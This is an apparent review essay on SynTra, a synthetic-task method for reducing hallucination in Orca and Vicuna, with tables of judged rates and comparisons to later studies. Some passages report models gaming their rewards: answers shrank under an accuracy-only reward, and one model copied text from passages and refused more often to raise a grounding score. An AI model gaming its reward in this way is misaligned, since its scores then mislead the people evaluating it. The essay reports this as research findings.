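Checking answers takes less time than it did in 2023, which weakens one reason for using SynTra. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a checker that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. The original version took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, and used the scores as a reward during training.

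Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained directly on clinical notes in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, using GPT-4o to check each note against the doctor-patient conversation. They used about 800 conversations, with three notes for each and at most three passes, or roughly 7,200 notes. GPT-4o was affordable partly because the training was so small, whereas SynTra used 100,000 examples. The share of claims that the conversation supported rose from 89% to 91% on ACI-Bench, the set of medical conversations that Jones and colleagues also used for testing.

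The other worry, that an approximate check might measure the wrong thing, has proved more justified. When Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers. They then rewarded detail too. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward also scored relevance.

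A model can also get a high score by copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-weight model for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The share of its text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Adding a KL penalty, similar in purpose to SynTra's reference loss, stopped the extra copying, but the model's refusal rate was then more than double what it had been before training. The names task has a related weakness, because its correct answer is always copied word for word.

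Researchers have continued to use synthetic tasks despite such problems. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 artificial questions, each with a passage and a short answer that a program could check. In early experiments, the models tended to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write long answers. The team then had the model write a long answer as well as a short one, and rewarded the long answer if the model could find the correct short answer from it without seeing the passage.

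## Whether SynTra reduced hallucination on real tasks

Training on lists of names made Orca and Vicuna hallucinate fewer names. Jones and colleagues then tested whether the models also hallucinated less when working from real documents. Orca's clinical notes improved a good deal on the team's main measure. Most of the other changes were small, and Vicuna got slightly worse at answering questions about meetings.

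### The tests

The models answered 1,000 questions that people had typed into Bing, using ten retrieved passages for each (from the MS MARCO dataset). They also answered 852 questions about meetings (QMSum) and wrote clinical notes from 207 doctor-patient conversations (ACI-Bench).

Orca and Vicuna could handle only 2,048 tokens of prompt and output combined. For questions about meetings, the team therefore supplied only the transcript lines relevant to each question, and kept only prompts under 1,800 tokens. The results don't show how the models would perform on the full transcript of a long meeting.

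GPT-4 compared each output with its source text and scored how well the source supported it, from 0 to 10. Any score below 10 counted as a hallucination, so a note with one invented detail counted the same as a note with ten. The untrained models received the same written instruction to use only the supplied context.

### Judged hallucination rates

The table gives the percentage of outputs in which GPT-4 found something unsupported. Standard errors are 0.9 to 1.6 points for search and meetings, and 2.6 to 3.6 points for clinical notes.

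| Model and training | Search | Meetings | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, none | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca, postfix, names only | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Orca, postfix, names and reference data | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca, all weights, names only | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| Orca, all weights, names and reference data | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
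| Vicuna, none | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna, postfix, names only | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna, postfix, names and reference data | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna, all weights, names only | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Vicuna, all weights, names and reference data | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

With the postfix and reference data, Orca's average fell by 7.5 points, and clinical notes supplied about 82% of that gain. Their rate fell by 18.4 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so luck in the choice of conversations is an unlikely explanation. The drops of 1.7 points on search and 2.3 on meetings are only slightly larger than their standard errors, about 1.4 and 1.8, and could be noise. (These estimates treat the two sets of outputs as independent. A comparison prompt by prompt would be more precise, but the paper has none.)

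The average also gives the 207 clinical notes as much weight as the 1,000 search answers. With every output weighted equally, Orca's hallucination rate fell from about 18.1% to 14.5%, and Vicuna's fell only from 30.8% to 30.0%.

Jones and colleagues write that SynTra reduced hallucination for every task and model, but with the postfix, Vicuna's rate on meetings rose from 31.4% to 33.3%. The claim holds only if full fine-tuning also counts as SynTra and the better of the two methods is used in each case, which means fine-tuning for Vicuna's meetings and the postfix for its clinical notes. Anyone applying SynTra to a new task would not know in advance which to choose. The team also reports Orca's gain on clinical notes as 16 points, but its own table shows 18.4. The 16 may come from the difference between Orca's two postfixes on that task, which is 16.2 points.

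Nearly all of Orca's gain on clinical notes appeared only when the team added reference data. Restored line breaks can't explain this, because the postfix hardly changed Orca's use of line breaks even without those data. Some other accidental pattern must be responsible, or the gain is partly chance. The standard errors cover only the choice of test prompts, not how much the rate would vary if the team trained the postfix again.

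Full fine-tuning beat the postfix on the names task but raised Orca's average hallucination rate on real documents from 25.8% to 31.5%, even with reference data. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can improve on a synthetic task while getting worse on real ones. It is weaker evidence that the postfix is better in general, because the team tried two learning rates and three lengths for the postfix but took its fine-tuning settings from Vicuna's developers without adjusting them. On Vicuna, the two methods performed almost equally well.

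The team chose the postfix settings by Orca's results on real search questions, which qualifies the abstract's statement that the names task was the only supervision. This tuning probably had a modest effect, since Orca gained least on search. However, Jones and colleagues suggest that Vicuna gained less than Orca partly because they did no such tuning for it. If so, a new user would still need to measure hallucination on real documents, though far less often than if they trained on them.

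### GPT-4 as judge

The team first used a published prompt to have GPT-4 classify whether the source supported the output, contradicted it or contained too little information to tell. This gave hallucination rates under 3%, which the team considered far too low. The team then wrote a new prompt to have GPT-4 check each piece of information, especially numbers, dates and names, and list anything unsupported, while accepting paraphrases. With that prompt, the rates for the untrained models ranged from 12% to 50%.

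The stricter prompt may well be more accurate, but Jones and colleagues don't explain how they established that the earlier rates were too low, and they report no comparison between GPT-4's verdicts and those of human readers. They also kept the prompt private because it is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement. Orca's 47% on clinical notes therefore means little by itself. Comparisons within the table are safer, though the prompt could still favour one training method if it catches some kinds of error better than others.

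Newer work relies less on a single judge. For some of the summaries in *LongNovel* (2026), a test of hallucination detection on novels, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 independently scored the text and gave reasons, then Gemini 3 Flash read both assessments and decided. The reasons were meant to help avoid marking a summary as hallucinated merely because it was too simple. The three models could still make the same mistakes.

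### Did the models simply say less?

A test that fails an output for one unsupported statement favours short outputs, because they make fewer statements. To check whether the models were leaving out information, the team used a Microsoft medical text tool to pick out entities such as drugs, symptoms and quantities in the clinical notes. They then counted how many also appeared in the conversation (grounded) and how many did not (ungrounded).

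In the table, the grounded share is the number of grounded entities divided by all entities, calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Model and training | Ungrounded entities | Grounded entities | Grounded share | Judged hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, none | 9.9 | 17.2 | 63% | 47.0% |
| Orca, postfix, names only | 7.8 | 16.0 | 67% | 44.8% |
| Orca, postfix, names and reference data | 8.0 | 16.9 | 68% | 28.6% |
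| Orca, all weights, names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.1 | 71% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna, none | 9.4 | 17.6 | 65% | 50.2% |
| Vicuna, postfix, names only | 4.7 | 11.2 | 70% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna, postfix, names and reference data | 6.3 | 15.0 | 70% | 42.3% |
| Vicuna, all weights, names and reference data | 5.3 | 14.5 | 73% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 16.2 | 21.8 | 57% | not measured |
| Llama 2 7B, postfix, names and reference data | 12.7 | 20.4 | 62% | not measured |
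| Llama 2 13B, none | 14.1 | 22.6 | 62% | not measured |
| Llama 2 13B, postfix, names and reference data | 7.1 | 14.0 | 66% | not measured |

With the postfix and reference data, Orca lost 19.2% of its ungrounded entities and only 1.4% of its grounded ones, so its notes did not improve by becoming emptier. Vicuna lost 32.3% and 14.8%. (The paper's text gives 36.5% for Vicuna's ungrounded entities, but in the table that number belongs to other settings.)

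The results for Llama 2, which Jones and colleagues added in the ICLR version, are less reassuring. SynTra cut the 13-billion-weight model's ungrounded entities by 49.1%, but it also cut the grounded ones by 38.1%, which is a serious loss in a medical record. Jones and colleagues call the Llama 2 results comparable to the others, which is fair for the 7-billion-weight model but overstates how well the larger one did. They did not have GPT-4 judge either model because they lacked the resources.

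Cutting entities at random would reduce grounded and ungrounded entities by the same percentage. In all four models, ungrounded entities fell by more, and the share of entities that were grounded rose by four or five points, so the postfix did more than shorten the notes indiscriminately. Even so, a doctor might reasonably choose the original Llama 2 13B and remove more errors, rather than use a version that omits over a third of the details from the conversation.

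However, the entity counts don't support the GPT-4 judge's most striking result. GPT-4 put Orca's hallucination rate at 28.6% when the team used reference data and 44.8% when it didn't, but Orca's notes contained about the same number of ungrounded entities either way. With Vicuna, the postfix trained on names alone halved the number of ungrounded entities, while the hallucination rate judged by GPT-4 rose to 83.1%.

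Both measures have faults that could produce such conflicts. The medical tool makes mistakes, such as extracting "rib" from "prescribe", and a model's paraphrase may count as ungrounded. The average note from untrained Orca had about ten ungrounded entities, but GPT-4 found nothing unsupported in over half of the notes, so many of those entities were probably harmless. The counts also miss errors that involve grounded entities. If a patient denies chest pain and the note reports it, "chest pain" still counts as grounded even though the note is wrong. Human readers would have to judge which measure is more accurate.

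Jones and colleagues also compared the outputs with answers written by people, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words. On the search task, Orca's score rose from 25.3 to 29.7 and Vicuna's from 22.1 to 23.8. On the meeting task, the scores barely changed. The team takes these results as further evidence of less hallucination, since invented content should make an output less like the human answer.

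That inference is shaky. When the team fine-tuned all of Orca's weights on names alone, its overlap score on search also rose, to 28.8, while its judged hallucination rate nearly doubled. Overlap can improve just because a wordy answer gets closer in length to the human one. This may have happened with Llama 2 13B, whose score rose from 13.0 to 20.5 on search but fell from 19.7 to 18.0 on meetings. The team reported no overlap scores for clinical notes, where missing details matter most.

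Jones and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the reference data if a model omits too much. Adding these data restored many of Vicuna's grounded entities, raising the count from 11.2 per note to 15.0. But the team tried only an equal mix, which did not prevent the losses in Llama 2 13B. The largest loss was in Vicuna after full fine-tuning on names alone, when grounded entities fell from 17.6 per note to 0.2. The team advises against using that version.

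### Later training on synthetic tasks

Later studies support the idea that skills can transfer from artificial tasks to real documents, but most measure correct answers rather than invented statements. In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) used the task most similar to the names task, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B to look up numbers in long lists. GPT-3.5 was already about 99% accurate on the simple version, so they gave it a harder one. They then asked questions about 20 real documents, only one of which held the answer. When that document was tenth, fine-tuning improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by 10.5%.

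They used only 150 training examples for GPT-3.5 and 350 for Mistral, while SynTra used 100,000. They also found that training worked better when the prompt specified the layout of the answer, because training could then focus on finding the number. Specifying the layout might have helped on the names task too.

Si and colleagues targeted unsupported statements directly with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions based on them. Some questions required several steps, and some passages were mixed with irrelevant ones. Other passages contained a deliberately false fact, so that the model had to follow the passage rather than its memory.

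The next table shows their results on long outputs, measured as the percentage of outputs in which a checking model found every statement supported. Higher is better for this measure, whereas lower is better for SynTra's rate.

| Model and training | News summaries | Simplified texts | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 |
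| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 63.4 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 55.2 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 86.1 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o, none | 80.7 | 88.1 | 70.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the synthetic questions made both models worse at all of these tasks, much as it did with Orca. Reinforcement learning on the same questions made both models better at all of them, but this depended on the separate reward for long answers. GPT-4o rated the quality of Llama's long outputs at 64.3 before training, 79.7 after training with the full method, and 23.5 after training without that reward.

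Llama's average over 11 datasets rose by 22.6 points, but much of that came from short-answer tests scored on exact wording. On one of these, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of answers that contained the right fact rose from 59.3% to 84.9%, so the model had mostly learned to answer in the expected form. The two small trained models beat GPT-4o on the overall average, but GPT-4o beat both on all three long-output tasks.

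Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They trained small Qwen3 models on program-generated arithmetic stories, then tested them on real questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.59 before training, 0.58 after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 0.67 after reinforcement learning instead. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.36 before training, 0.40 after fine-tuning, and 0.48 after reinforcement learning.

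One plausible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed answer word for word, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any route to a correct one. Jones and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, though the names task would suit it. According to *LongRLVR* (2026), however, rewarding only the final answer teaches a model little about finding evidence in long documents, and reinforcement learning works better with an extra reward for picking out the right passages.

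Artificial mistakes may also differ too much from real ones. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this argument against training on summaries with deliberately inserted errors, and instead uses annotated errors from real model summaries. SynTra avoids part of the problem because the model makes its own mistakes on the names task. But nearly all of those mistakes are of one kind, and the model learns little from copying names about how to avoid errors such as attributing a real symptom to the wrong patient.

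Synthetic data can also reduce false answers from memory, a problem SynTra did not address. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, call SynTra the closest earlier work to their method, Prereq-Tune. They first taught Llama 3 8B facts about fictional people through a removable set of extra weights. They then trained a second set to write biographies from those facts, and removed the first. When the model wrote about real people, 45% of its claims were correct, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Fine-tuning on the fictional biographies without the first step resulted in only 15%, presumably because it taught the model to make up details about people it knew nothing about.

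By late 2026, developers were using synthetic tasks to train much larger models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion weights, trained partly on documents that a program generates from a database. The program has the correct answers, so it can score the model without a judge. Reflection AI did this because model judges become less reliable as documents get longer, but it also kept an exercise in which a judge checks every claim in a long answer. After training that included both, Beam answered 67% of questions correctly on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long texts. Reflection AI published no results for a model trained without the synthetic tasks, and LongBench-v2 doesn't count unsupported statements, so it is unclear how much the synthetic tasks reduced hallucination.
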